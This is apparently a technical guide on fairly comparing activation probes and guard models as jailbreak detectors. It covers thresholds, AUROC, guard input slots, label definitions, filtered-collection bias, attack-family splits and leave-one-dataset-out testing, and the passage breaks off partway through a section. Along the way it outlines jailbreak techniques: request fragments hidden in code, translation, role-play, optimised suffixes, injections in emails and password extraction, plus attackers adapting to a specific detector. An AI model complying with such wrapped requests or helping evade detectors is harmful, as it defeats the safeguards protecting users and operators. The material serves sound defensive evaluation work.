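# How to compare activation probes and guard models fairly as jailbreak detectors

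## Probes, guard models and the question a comparison answers

Developers of large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Refusal training does not stop every jailbreak, so companies that run these models often add a detector, which screens incoming prompts by estimating how likely each one is to be a jailbreak. One kind of detector, the activation probe, is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Another kind, the guard model, is a separate language model or text classifier that reads the prompt itself. The protected model is the model whose users' requests the detector screens.

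Researchers have compared probes with guard models many times, and their results disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the comparison. Such a comparison can answer at least three different questions, and a detector that does better on one can do worse on another.

### What a jailbreak is made of

Every jailbreak has an underlying harmful request and a wrapping that keeps the model from refusing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a forbidden question into pieces, hid the pieces as function return values in a code file, and told the model to reassemble the question and answer it. Other attackers translate the request into Zulu, set it inside a role-play, or append a string of characters that a search algorithm found to weaken refusals. Jailbreaks made by the same method form an attack family.

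The same request can appear in many attack families, each of which can also carry other requests. The attack family can affect detection more than the request does. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) combined 850 different harmful requests with the template and suffixes of a single attack family, and tested the prompts on a detector that uses Llama-2's internal activations. The detector flagged 11.2% of the prompts, compared with 93.5% when the suffix was removed.

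### From a prompt to a score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation vector, usually a list of some thousands of numbers. The simplest probe takes one such vector, h, from a chosen layer and a chosen token, and computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (1.5, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −1, then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. Training a probe means finding values of w and b that separate prompts labelled as attacks from prompts labelled as benign, without changing the protected model.

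The choice of layer and token can greatly change the result. The probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a vector of 4,096 numbers from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message. Moving four tokens later, to the end of the formatted prompt, raised the probe's accuracy on one set of harmful requests from 43% to 65% but lowered it on a set of attacks hidden in emails from 71% to 29%. Other probes combine the scores of many tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built several of these at Google DeepMind because the harmful part of a long prompt may be a small fraction of it and averaging can dilute the signal. A result for one probe may therefore not hold for others.

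A guard model starts again from the text. A second network runs its own forward pass, which means that it pushes the same words through all of its own layers, and it ends with a verdict. Many guards write the verdict out as text: Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, give "Label: Unsafe" as an example, which takes four tokens to generate. A written label is only a yes or a no, and to get a score one has to look at the probabilities behind it. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did this for a related task, spotting conversations in which a lot is at stake. They gave a language model two possible continuations, one for each verdict, and compared how likely the model found them. For harmful and safe prompts the same method gives

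score = e^(L_harmful) / (e^(L_harmful) + e^(L_safe))

where each L is the log-likelihood of one continuation. This is the same as sigmoid(L_harmful − L_safe), so both detectors end in the same kind of number. What differs is the computation behind it: the protected model's in the case of the probe, and the guard's own in the case of the guard. A comparison that keeps only the guard's written label loses the score, and with it any way to make the guard stricter or more lenient.

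### Thresholds, rates and AUROC

A detector flags every prompt that scores above a threshold. The ten invented prompts below are in order of the score that a detector gave them.

| Prompt | Attack family | Underlying request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Role-play | Phishing email | 0.95 |
| Attack | Role-play | Password-stealing program | 0.88 |
| Benign: how would a burglar in my novel open a window? | – | – | 0.72 |
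| Attack | Optimised suffix | Phishing email | 0.64 |
| Attack | Optimised suffix | Password-stealing program | 0.58 |
| Benign: how do I kill a Linux process? | – | – | 0.41 |
| Attack | Translation | Phishing email | 0.35 |
| Benign: what was a trebuchet? | – | – | 0.22 |
| Benign: why does my Python loop never end? | – | – | 0.08 |
| Benign: a recipe for lentil soup | – | – | 0.03 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacks it flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags one of the five benign prompts and four of the five attacks, so the false-positive rate is 20% and the detection rate is 80%. At 0.8, the false-positive rate drops to zero and the detection rate to 40%. Detection now varies widely by attack family, since the detector catches both role-play attacks and misses the other three attacks.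 It misses the phishing request in two of its three wrappings.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counted as half. Five attacks and five benign prompts make 25 pairs. The two role-play attacks outscore all five benign prompts, the two suffix attacks outscore four each, and the translated attack outscores three. The attack therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

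A detector can have a good AUROC and still detect attacks poorly at any threshold an operator would accept. On Llama-2, the detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for the original form of the suffix family that Tehabsim and colleagues used, but it caught only 11.4% of those attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts.

### Which released detector to deploy

Someone who runs a chatbot and has to pick a detector today wants an as-shipped comparison, with each detector in the form its makers released, including its own training data and size. Both detectors must face the same test prompts under the same definition of harm, and at the same false-positive rate. Nearly everything else may differ. If the makers of a guard model trained it on several hundred thousand labelled prompts, the operator gets the benefit of that work, and there is no reason to take it away for the test. (Attacks that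 one detector has already met in training are another matter, because catching them is weak evidence about the attacks of next month.)

Fomin comes close to this design. The test compared a probe, which never trained on the dataset under test, with two released detectors from Meta, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard. At similar false-positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for LlamaGuard), the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and LlamaGuard caught 28.9%. On plainly worded harmful requests, LlamaGuard did better, catching 97.4% to the probe's 64.7%. An operator who knows which kind of prompt is the bigger worry can use these figures more or less directly, though Fomin released the probe's code but not the trained probe. The figures are poor evidence on whether activations reveal jailbreaks better than text does. Meta trained LlamaGuard for plain harmful requests, as Fomin points out, and its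 training data may explain both results.

### Whether activations carry more usable signal than text

That question calls for a controlled comparison in which only the input differs, with activations for the probe and text for the guard model. Both classifiers need the same training prompts and labels, about the same tuning effort, the same test prompts and the same false-positive rate. The guard's several hundred thousand extra examples, a legitimate advantage for the operator above, are a confound here, because if the guard wins, nobody can tell whether the text or the extra data explains the win. Training data can equally favour the probe, when its makers train it on prompts from the benchmark they test it on.

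In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) report that on their main task, detecting breaches of written regulations, their activation readout reached an AUROC of 0.952, against 0.749 for Llama Guard 3. They caution against relying on that result because the readout had learned from examples of the task and the guard had not. When they held out each of eleven datasets in turn, the readout's mean AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a simple classifier on the words of the text. The two still differed widely on individual datasets. The readout scored 0.783 against the classifier's 0.523 on the regulatory dataset, and 0.549 against 0.865 on a set of legal questions.

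This sort of word-based classifier, trained on the same data as the probe, is a text-only baseline and the control that takes the fewest resources. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728 at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, while probes on four models reached 0.878 to 0.931. On a second dataset, without retraining, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. Using activations improved the AUROC there for all four models, but by only 0.03 for one of them.

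This crude baseline is useful because a probe may itself detect little more than the form of a sentence. *False Sense of Security* (2025) replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The accuracy of its probes fell by 60 to 90 percentage points, which the paper takes as a sign that they had learned sentence patterns.

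But a word counter is a weak text baseline, because it lacks the pretraining that a probe draws on through the protected model. A fairer comparison is with a language model of the protected model's size, fine-tuned on the probe's training examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran roughly this test in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, training every detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The full-size fine-tuned classifier outperformed every linear probe. The better probes performed between two much smaller classifiers, which needed about 2% and 9% of the protected model's compute. This suggests that a linear probe gets less out of the same examples than full fine-tuning on the text does.

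### Which detector finds more for the same compute

For an operator with little compute to spare, the results of the same experiment favor probes instead. A probe reuses activations the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute, whereas a guard model needs its own forward pass. The best of the probes that added almost no compute beat a guard that used 2% of the protected model's compute, and nothing else in the test did as well with so little.

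An equal-compute comparison must use the same added compute per prompt, the same test prompts and the same false-positive rate for both detectors. Their size and architecture may differ, because the aim is to learn how best to use that compute. Their training data may differ if the choice is between finished products but should match if it is between designs, so whoever runs the test has to state which choice they mean. A probe gets its activations without extra compute only if the protected model would run anyway and the operator has access to its internals, which a customer of a closed model does not.

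The comparison also depends on the measure. McKenzie and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as mid-sized language models on AUROC, with roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%.

### A published mixture, and an invented example

Published comparisons often fall between these designs. Jiao and colleagues built SIREN, a detector of harmful content that reads the internal layers of a general-purpose model, and compared it with guard models built on the same base models. They hold that this matching isolates the effect of their approach, but they trained SIREN on the training portions of the seven benchmarks in the test and ran the guards as released. With a base model of 4 billion parameters, SIREN averaged 86.7 on F1 (a measure that combines missed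 attacks and false alarms) and the guard averaged 83.4. More than half of that gap comes from one benchmark, where SIREN led by 91.2 to 78.3, and the guard was ahead on two others. The result is hard to use as a controlled comparison because the training data differ, and as an as-shipped comparison it favours SIREN. SIREN also won on a further benchmark that it had not trained on, which is better evidence for an operator, although the training data still differed.

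Suppose a company has trained a probe on its protected model with 5,000 labelled prompts. It can also download a guard model that was fine-tuned from the same base model on 500,000. The company collects 1,000 attacks that are new to both detectors and sets each detector to flag 1% of benign prompts. The guard catches 720 attacks and the probe catches 610, so the company should deploy the guard if it can afford to run it on every prompt. A researcher at the company then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the probe's 5,000 prompts and repeats the test. This second guard catches 540, so the probe does better when both are trained on the same data. The company's budget turns out to cover only enough extra compute to run the original guard on one prompt in ten, picked at random. Even a guard that never missed would then catch only about 100 of the 1,000 attacks. The original guard catches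 about 72, while the probe, which runs on every prompt, still catches 610.

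## Giving both detectors the same inputs, labels and attack prompts

The company in the example above had to choose what text to show the guard, which prompts to call attacks and where to find 1,000 of them before it could count any catches. Choices like these can determine which detector does better, even before anyone trains one.

### What each detector reads

A protected model rarely receives a prompt as bare text. The surrounding software places the prompt in a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens that mark where each part of the conversation begins. The template may also hold a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and definitions of tools the model can use, such as a search engine or an email account. A probe can draw on all this context because it reads the activations the protected model produces while processing it. A guard model has its own template,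 often with one slot for a user's prompt and another for a model's response, so the tester has to decide which text to put in each slot.

Sadhu and colleagues found out how much the slot matters by getting it wrong first. Their task is regulatory compliance, not jailbreak detection, and each test case pairs a written rule with a scenario. A tester can put the scenario in the prompt slot, as something a user submitted, or in the response slot, as something to judge against the rule. An earlier draft of their paper used the prompt slot for three guards that do better with the other one. These are the AUROCs for both slots, along with those of a fourth guard:

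| Guard model | Prompt slot | Response slot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.785 | 0.875 | 0.090 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.689 | 0.749 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.885 | 0.908 | 0.023 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.720 | 0.735 | 0.015 |

The correction reverses one result. Jiao and colleagues' detector, SIREN, scored 0.697 on the same task, which is higher than Llama Guard 3's score with the prompt slot but lower than its score with the response slot. The paper's own activation readout scored highest in both cases.

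On three further datasets, covering finance, law and medicine, WildGuard did little better than guessing when using the prompt slot (0.51 to 0.60) but scored 0.78 to 0.97 when using the response slot. Llama Guard 3 did very slightly better with the prompt slot on the medical set, so a tester can't simply use the same slot for everything. Sadhu and colleagues score each guard by its better slot, which favors the guards because the choice is based on the test cases themselves. A stricter test would choose the slot using separate prompts.

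A mismatch can even push a detector below chance. One dataset in the same paper is labelled by whether a model's response complied with a harmful request or refused it. WildGuard's AUROC on it was 0.331. A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge had an AUROC of 0.129, which means it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Sadhu and colleagues ruled out an error in the labels and traced the result to the question in the templates, which is whether the *request* is harmful. The HarmBench classifier, which scores the request and response together, had an AUROC above 0.999.

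A similar mistake is possible with probes. The readout in that paper uses activations from the last token, and its AUROC fell to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the scenario.

A fair test would show the system prompt to both detectors and attach it to some benign messages as well. Two of the datasets that Fomin used consist of attempts to get a model to reveal a password, and both use the same system prompt, which contains the password. Without seeing that prompt, a detector may be unable to tell that "spell it backwards" is an attack. But because these datasets contain only attacks, a detector that does see the system prompt could learn to flag any input that contains it, regardless of the user's message.

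A guard model may be unable to take inputs that include tool definitions. PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard cannot represent them, so Fomin left both guards' scores blank for attacks that arrive through a tool's output, where the probe caught nearly every attack. For two other text detectors, Fomin flattened each conversation into plain text with speaker labels. This produces a score, but the detectors may not have been trained on that kind of input.

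How to treat the blank depends on what the comparison is meant to answer. An operator whose chatbot uses tools can reasonably count these attacks as misses, because the guard would not help against them. In a controlled comparison of activations with text, the same misses are very weak evidence against text, since a text classifier that could read the tool definitions might have caught the attacks. In both cases, a tester should average the two detectors' results over the same categories.

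### The wording of the question

A judge model also needs instructions, which a tester can word in many ways. Fomin tried four versions of the instructions on Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that the probe reads, using 10,054 prompts. Some prompts were benign, and the rest contained indirect injections, which are commands hidden in material that a model processes for a user, such as an email.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
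|---|---|---|
| Judge, basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, instructions that name indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, with three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, in the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

With the basic instructions, the judge catches only a sixth as many attacks as the probe. The security analyst version makes the judge look better than the probe if false positives are ignored, but it flagged 91.1% of one set of benign emails. The version with worked examples gives the most useful comparison because its false-positive rate almost equals the probe's, and there the probe leads by 22 percentage points.

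In the first two rows of the table, naming the attack doubled the judge's detection rate and lowered its false-positive rate, so the judge got better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. This suggests that rewording does more than make a judge stricter or more lenient, and that choosing a proper threshold would not fully account for it.

The amount of output a judge can use for reasoning also affects its results. Fomin's fifth version asked the judge to think step by step, but it produced no usable verdicts on the attack prompts because the output ran out first. Sadhu and colleagues gave a judge of the same size a set of cases that it could solve only by combining the rule with the scenario. Its AUROC was 0.507, about chance, when it had to answer in one token. Letting it reason first raised this to 0.849, though on a sample of only 160 cases and with more computation.

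Testers usually try several layers and token positions before choosing a probe. The guard model should get about as much tuning, on prompts that are not in the final test.

### What counts as a hit

Researchers use at least three definitions of what a detector should flag. A *harmful request* is a request for something the model should refuse, however plainly the user words it. A *jailbreak attempt* is a prompt written to get around the refusal. A *jailbreak that worked* is an attempt that got the model to comply. The five invented prompts below show how these definitions can lead to different labels for the same prompt.

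| Prompt | What the model did | Harmful request | Jailbreak attempt | Jailbreak that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email, asked for plainly | Refused | Yes | No | No |
| Phishing email, inside a role-play | Refused | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phishing email, in translation | Complied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The operator's password, inside a role-play | Refused | No | Yes | No |
| A recipe for lentil soup | Answered | No | No | No |

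A perfect detector of harmful requests flags the three phishing prompts. If the benchmark labels jailbreak attempts as positives, it catches only two of the three attacks and flags one of the two prompts labeled benign. A perfect detector of jailbreak attempts gets the same scores on a benchmark that labels harmful requests as positives. If only successful jailbreaks are positives, both detectors catch the one success and appear to have a false-positive rate of 50%.

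ProtectAI trained its text classifier on prompt injections. In Fomin's test, the classifier caught every password-extraction prompt but none of the plain harmful requests. An average detection rate would count those missed requests as failures, but detecting requests that don't try to hijack the model is arguably outside the classifier's purpose.

Detectors that use a model's internals depend on the definition in the same way. Sadhu and colleagues also tested GradSafe, which compares the gradients a prompt produces in a model with those of reference examples. Gradients measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its weights. GradSafe scored 0.564 on regulatory compliance with its usual references for unsafe prompts, and 0.908 with sixteen pairs of compliance examples instead.

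Of the three definitions, "a jailbreak that worked" is closest to what an operator worries about, but it is the hardest to label. Someone has to run each prompt on a model and judge the response, and these judgments are unreliable. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 completions that HarmBench's grading had labelled harmful and found that only 3 met the stricter standard of harm someone could act on. The sample is small, but if it was random, the true share is probably below a fifth. They therefore report their detection rates as the share of attack prompts detected and make no claim about how much harm a detector would prevent.

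Automated graders can also miss successful attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to grade whether attacks had succeeded in 8,003 responses. The grader refused to grade 240 of them. A second grader counted 167 of those as successes, so treating a refusal to grade as a failed attack would have hidden many successful ones. When the first grader received exactly the same prompt twice, it changed its verdict on success in 4.7% of cases. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the automated labels, and counted 494 successes where those labels had 402.

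Success also depends on the protected model. The attacks in that study succeeded about five times as often on one model as on the other, so the same request may well succeed on the first and fail on the second. A guard model that reads only the prompt gets no information about which model will answer it. A probe reads the protected model's activations, which may contain signs of whether that model is about to comply. A benchmark that includes both successful and failed jailbreaks, but labels only the successful ones as positive, could therefore favour the probe for a reason largely unrelated to recognising attacks.

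For a detector that screens prompts, "jailbreak attempt" is usually the most workable positive label, because it doesn't require anyone to grade a response. Plain harmful requests then need their own category, since counting them as benign would inflate the false positive rate of every guard trained to catch them.

### Where the attack prompts come from

People who collect jailbreaks often keep only the ones that worked, which makes the collection a biased test. Suppose a probe and a guard each catch 600 of 1,000 attacks, including 500 that both catch. If a researcher builds a benchmark from only the 400 attacks that got past the guard, the guard will catch none of them, while the probe will catch 100, or 25%. If the researcher had filtered with the probe instead, the two scores would be swapped.

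In general, if the guard catches a share g of all attacks, the probe catches a share p and both catch a share j, then on the attacks that the guard missed

probe's detection rate = (p − j) / (1 − g)

and the guard's detection rate is zero, however good it is.

A milder form of this lopsided test is easy to produce by accident. Suppose that one fifth of a benchmark comes from the filtered collection and the rest is unfiltered. The guard's detection rate is then 0.8 × 60% = 48% and the probe's is 48% + 0.2 × 25% = 53%, an apparent gap of five percentage points between two equally good detectors.

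Attacks selected because they succeeded against the protected model need more care, since no detector was used to select them. They are still likely to hurt the probe's results more than the guard's. The probe reads the same activations that led the model to comply, and if a jailbreak works by preventing the model from recognizing a request as harmful, those activations may contain little sign of harm for the probe to detect. The guard is a separate network that was not used to select the prompts.

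Some of Alotaibi and Ahmed's results fit this account. They tested a probe and a separate guard model on attacks prepared against a model with no safeguards, the same model whose activations the probe reads. The probe had caught most plain harmful requests but stopped almost none of these attacks, while the guard stopped nearly all of them. It isn't clear how much of this difference is due to selection, because a small linear probe might have missed such attacks even if nobody had picked them for their success.

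They also come close to measuring the other kind of bias, which comes from preparing attacks against a particular safeguard. With the guard left out, attacks did only about two percentage points better against the safeguard they had been prepared for than against the others. But this figure comes from a single run, and most of the safeguards in that comparison barely interfered with the attacks, so the attacker had little to adapt to. The bias could be considerably larger between two detectors that both work.

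The simplest way to avoid a biased set of attack prompts is to collect the prompts before running either detector and to keep the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. A tester using an existing collection can at least find out which model or filter its prompts had to get past, and report results on those prompts separately.

### Shared prompts and attacks aimed at one detector

Even an unfiltered collection measures only how well the detectors handle attacks written without either of them in mind. A determined attacker will adapt to whichever detector is in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities, or estimands, that a test might estimate. They devised these to study whether several safeguards stacked around one model fail together, not to rank a probe against a guard. But the estimands differ in which prompts each safeguard faces, and anyone comparing two detectors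 has to decide that too.

*Prompt-level co-failure* is about shared prompts. Both safeguards see exactly the same input, and the tester records how often both fail. If a share m₁ of the attacks gets past the first detector and a share m₂ gets past the second, then

share past both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. In the example above, each detector missed 40% of the attacks. With uncorrelated misses (ρ = 0), only 16% would get past both. In fact 300 of the 1,000 attacks did, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.58. So the second detector is worth having, but it brings the misses down from 400 to 300 and not to 160.

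Giving a probe and a guard the same prompts suits most comparisons, because any difference in the results must then come from the detectors. A tester should also run the prompts with no detector in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed did this, they found that several safeguards had barely changed the model's responses to the attacks. Two of these safeguards agreed perfectly because neither had blocked any prompts, so their agreement was not evidence that they worked in similar ways.

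*Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* keeps only the underlying request the same. The attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard, and the tester records which requests get through. The results can differ greatly from those of running both detectors on the same prompts. For example, an attacker might get each of ten harmful requests past the probe with one wording and past the guard with another, where each detector would have caught the wording that fooled the other. Both detectors would score zero if each were tested only on the prompts written to fool it. On all twenty prompts, each would catch half, and together they would catch all of them.

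Attacks of this kind are the right test of which detector holds up better against someone trying to beat it, but they are harder to make fair. Both detectors need the same underlying requests, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. On one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two models, this difference in difficulty accounted for most of the agreement between safeguards. The attacker also needs to put equal effort into beating each detector. A guard model takes longer to query than a probe, so the attacker in this study consulted the guard less often, which may have made the guard look somewhat stronger than it is. The whole attack also needs repeating several times. Two runs on the second model seemed to clearly confirm the study's first result, but that confirmation disappeared after a third run.

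An operator who plans to run a probe and a guard together needs the remaining estimand, the *assembled-stack residual*, which is the share of attacks that succeed when the attacker targets the whole system at once. The other two tests can't measure this, because an attacker who can beat each detector separately may fail to find one prompt that beats both, and safeguards that alter the prompt or the model's instructions can change the input the others receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the measured residual with an estimate based on separate attacks on each safeguard. Wherever the data could distinguish the two, the measured residual was higher than the estimate.

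## Splitting the data by attack family

A probe needs one set of attack prompts for training and another for testing, and the rule for dividing them is called the split. If a test prompt shares a recognisable feature with the training prompts, such as the opening lines of a role-play, the probe can catch it without having learned anything that would help against new attacks. This leak of information from training to test inflates the result.

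A jailbreak's wrapping and its underlying request can each leak from the training data into the test set. Even a test prompt that shares neither may resemble the training prompts in style because it comes from the same dataset. The table lists the common splits, roughly from lenient to strict.

| Split | Rule | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance decides where each prompt goes | Wrappings, requests, sources |
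| Grouped by request | All versions of a request stay on one side | Wrappings, sources |
| Held-out family | One attack family appears only in the test | Requests, sources |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One dataset appears only in the test | Wrappings and requests that other datasets also contain |
| By date | Training prompts all predate the test prompts | Old attacks still in circulation |

The order is only approximate. The same attack family can appear in several datasets, for example, so holding out a dataset is not always stricter than holding out a family.

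### Five families built from the same 100 requests

Suppose a tester puts each of 100 harmful requests into five jailbreak templates, which gives 500 attacks in five families. Suppose also that two detectors have memorised parts of their training data and learned nothing general. The template memoriser flags any prompt whose template appeared in training. The request memoriser flags any prompt whose underlying request appeared in training, whatever the template. Neither flags benign prompts.

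| Split | Training attacks | Test attacks | Template memoriser catches | Request memoriser catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 400 | 100 | 100 | about 100 |
| Grouped by request | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Held-out family | 400 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Held-out family and held-out requests | 320 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Under the random split, each family has about 80 attacks in training, so the template memoriser catches everything. Each test attack also has four siblings, which carry the same request in the other wrappings. The chance that all four landed in the test set with it is

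99/499 × 98/498 × 97/497 × 96/496 ≈ 0.0015

so the request memoriser almost never meets a new request. Holding out only the requests exposes one of these detectors, and holding out only the family exposes the other. To expose both, the tester has to train on four families and 80 requests, and test on the fifth family with the other 20 requests.

Each run of this strict test leaves 160 of the 500 attacks out of both the training and test sets. Testing every attack once takes 25 training runs, one for each pairing of a family with a block of 20 requests, which requires little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a fine-tuned guard model. The 160 leftover attacks are still useful. Half of them put new requests in known wrappings and half put known requests in the new wrapping, so scoring the two groups separately shows which kind of novelty reduces detection more.

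In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 requests. They trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed, on data where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a random split, accuracy was above 80% on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two. When they instead held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn, mean accuracy mostly fell below 70% and was often worse than guessing.

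Part of the explanation may be that success rates differ so much between methods. On one of the five models, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%, so a probe that only recognises the method can often predict the outcome. It can't do this for a method absent from its training data. The held-out test also used the same 300 requests for training and testing, so new requests might have lowered the results further.

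Shared requests are easy to miss when the data come from several public sets. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, February 2025) describes a guardrail benchmark in which two of the attack sets start from the same list of harmful requests. One set adds optimised suffixes to the requests (GCG), and the other wraps them in text evolved by a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN). Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicate prompts, but two versions of the same request have different text, so both can remain.

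Software can do some of the grouping. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) run each cross-validation twice, once with random folds and once with near-copies kept in the same fold, and take the difference in F1 as an estimate of leakage. (Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the rest.) Two prompts count as near-copies if they share about 80% of their five-character sequences. This finds lightly edited templates, but it wouldn't match a request in Zulu with the same request in English. To group those, someone has to record the underlying request when building the dataset.

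Grouping by request can also fail when an attack family contains only one request, because the whole family then falls on one side of the split. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the released prompts of one suffix family all carried the same request, so they built their own version with 850.

### Who decides what a family is

The number of attack families depends on how finely a tester distinguishes between methods. Tehabsim and colleagues count twelve. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, both use a language model to write a jailbreak and repeatedly refine it. Three others are variants of one persuasion attack, with text generated by different models. Merging each of these two groups into a single family leaves nine. A tester might also merge the two suffix attacks, which would leave eight.

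The count matters because having a similar attack in the training data weakens the test. If a tester holds out TAP but trains on PAIR, the detector has already been trained on prompts refined by an attacking model. Catching TAP is then little evidence of how it would handle a new method. A better test keeps both out of the training data, and arguably the persuasion attacks as well, because a language model wrote those too.

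Many different wrappings can still belong to one attack family. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) combines harmful and harmless goals (requests) with many framings (wrappings) to get 6,269 prompts. A tester needs such a grid to hold out goals and framings at the same time. But GPT-4.1 wrote the new framings, following instructions to frame goals much as the seed prompts do, and the harmful seeds came from PAIR. Holding out some of these framings would therefore test a detector on new wording more than on a new attack method. The grid also has gaps, because not every goal makes sense in every framing.

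To check a proposed list of attack families, testers can train a detector on one family and test it on another. If it does nearly as well as a detector trained on the second family, the two belong together. Testers should run this check for both the probe and the guard model, since attacks that look unrelated as text may produce similar activations, and should merge two families if either detector transfers between them. They should fix the final list before anyone sees the comparison's results, so that nobody can choose a grouping that favors one detector.

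### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Public prompts often come without a label for the family or the request, but the tester always knows which dataset they came from. Leave-one-dataset-out uses that. With K datasets, the tester sets aside the first, trains on all the others, tests on the one set aside, and repeats this for each dataset. The result for dataset D_i is

LODO_i = M(f_−i, D_i)

where f_−i is the detector trained on every dataset except D_i, and M is a measure such as accuracy. Fomin borrowed the procedure from research on domain generalisation, which studies how models cope with kinds of data that were absent from their training, and applied it to probes that detect malicious prompts.

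The benchmark has 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. They include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, indirect injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary emails and questions. Fomin merged the two password datasets, which share a system prompt, and ran 17 rounds. These are the AUROCs for probes on four protected models, first with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and then with each dataset left out:

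| Protected model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUROCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures seems to be wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation suggests that the probe ranks about 4 in 1,000 pairs of attack and benign prompts in the wrong order. When whole datasets are left out of training, the estimate rises to about 88 in 1,000.

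Official test sets don't show how well a probe detects attacks from new sources. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on the six datasets that have one, because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. When a dataset was left out of training, the probe's accuracy on it fell by between 1.2 and 25.4 points. The drop also depended on the protected model. Probes caught 98.9% of one set of tool-based attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them on Qwen-3.5-2B.

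Some of the AUROC gap may come from scores shifting between probes. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so they have no AUROC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds. Each round has a different probe. If one probe gives higher scores than another, benign prompts from its round can outscore attacks from the other's round, even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. Cross-validation hardly has this problem, because its five probes train on nearly the same mixture. An operator who sets a single threshold would also be affected by these shifts, though.

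However, for the models other than Llama, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the left-out datasets, which slightly inflates the probe's results. Choosing the layer using only training data is stricter, but the scores may barely differ between layers. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that most layers scored near 1.0 on data set aside from the training set, so it used whichever of the best layers was closest to the middle of the model.

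### Why the source gives away the label

If a dataset contains only attacks or only benign prompts, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. A probe trained on both kinds of dataset can learn to treat text resembling an old office email as safe and text in the format of a particular attack collection as unsafe.

In Fomin's benchmark, a detector that used only this shortcut, recognising each prompt's source and always giving that source's more common label, would be right on about 90% of the prompts, based on the published sizes and attack shares of the datasets. The sources are also easy to recognise. A classifier trained to name the dataset from the raw activations was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. The shortcut helps little on a dataset left out of training, because the detector has never seen that source.

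The average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and benign prompts, so datasets with only one label do not fully explain it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested for the same shortcut by giving their two probes prompts from two harmless collections. A detector of harm should be unable to tell the collections apart, so its AUROC should be 0.5. One probe scored 0.792 and the other 0.866. The second probe scored only 0.643 at separating harmful from harmless prompts within one benchmark, so it was better at identifying a prompt's source than at detecting harm.

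Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B:

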